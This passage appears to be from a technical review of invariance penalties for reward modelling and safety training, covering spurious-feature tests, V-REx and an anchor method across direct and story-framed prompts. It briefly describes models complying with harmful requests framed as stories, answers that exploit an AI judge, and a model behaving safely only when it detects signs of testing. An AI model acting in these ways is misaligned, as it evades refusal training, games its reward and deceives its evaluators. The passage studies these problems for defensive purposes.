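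*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid naming attributes by splitting the features into a "causal" part, which predicts the reward, and a "non-causal" part. A gradient-reversal layer, as in DANN, strips the non-causal part of anything that predicts people's preferences. A further penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold.

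They tested this by adding a stock opening phrase to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in both. A standard reward model was 59.2% accurate, 11.4 points lower than when its training data had no added phrases. Their model reached 70.6%, a drop of 1.7 points.

This is a good result, but the limit on information is a more likely cause than the split, since an earlier method with this limit but no split lost only 4.0 points. The split does not explain the result because the phrase predicts people's choices in the training data. Gradient reversal therefore pushes the phrase out of the non-causal part, while the preference loss rewards keeping it in the causal part. Pooled data give no way to tell a spurious predictor from a causal one, just as they gave no way to separate colour from shape.

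Whole datasets can serve as environments too. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trains a reward model on labelled preferences from one source, and uses an adversarial critic to make the model's features for this data match its features for unlabelled answers from another source. This is domain adaptation, because training uses data from the target domain.

### Safety training in new situations

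A language model may refuse a harmful request when it is stated plainly but comply when it is part of a story. If we treat each way of asking as an environment, we can penalise any difference in the model's behaviour between environments. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* and found that V-REx made safety worse.

A 14-billion-parameter model was trained on several versions of each problem. Some were multiple-choice or true/false questions, which a program could mark reliably. Others needed free-form answers, which another language model judged less reliably. V-REx can close the gap in risk between the two kinds by improving the free-form answers or by making the others worse. If the risk is 0.1 on the multiple-choice and true/false questions and 0.5 on the free-form ones, the first kind has a weight of $1-0.4\lambda$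 in the V-REx gradient. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5, this weight is negative and training makes those answers worse.

Their alternative, anchor invariance regularisation (AIR), uses the reliably marked version as a fixed target:

$$\Omega_{\text{AIR}}=\sum_{c\ne\text{anchor}}\big(R_c-\operatorname{sg}[R_{\text{anchor}}]\big)^2 .$$

The stop-gradient symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ marks the anchor's risk as a constant, so the penalty changes only how the model handles the other versions. The table gives the share of problems where the model answered every version correctly. The new prompts came from different generating models and procedures.

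| Problems | Prompts | No penalty | V-REx | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Like those in training | 71.2% | 35.4% | 84.6% |
| Safety | New | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
| Moral reasoning | New | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Mathematics | New | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

V-REx did little harm in mathematics, where a program could mark most of the answers. This fits the explanation that unreliable marking causes the problem, which is a form of V-REx's trouble with noisier labels. AIR has a different weakness, because it makes the average rewards equal even if the program and the judge use different scales. If free-form answers score higher than the anchor, the penalty pushes their scores down. Wang, Yao and colleagues intend this to protect against answers that exploit the judge, but it would also penalise answers that are simply better.

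These gains are for new prompts on familiar kinds of problem. Safety training also has to handle a shift that it causes. As a language model learns to increase its reward, it produces kinds of answer that were rare in the preference data, and the reward model has to extrapolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* compares this to covariate shift. Preference data collected before training can't include all these answers, so an invariance penalty on the reward model may need new comparisons as the language model changes.

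The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods for a particular kind of shift can serve a corresponding safety goal. Whether these penalties serve a given goal depends on which features varied in training. Direct and role-play versions of the same request can teach a model to ignore role-play. But if every training prompt contains signs that the conversation is a test, comparing those prompts can't reveal whether the model behaves safely only when it sees such signs. Developers who suspect that a model relies on a particular cue can add it to some prompts at random and remove it from others, which gives a penalty the variation it needs.
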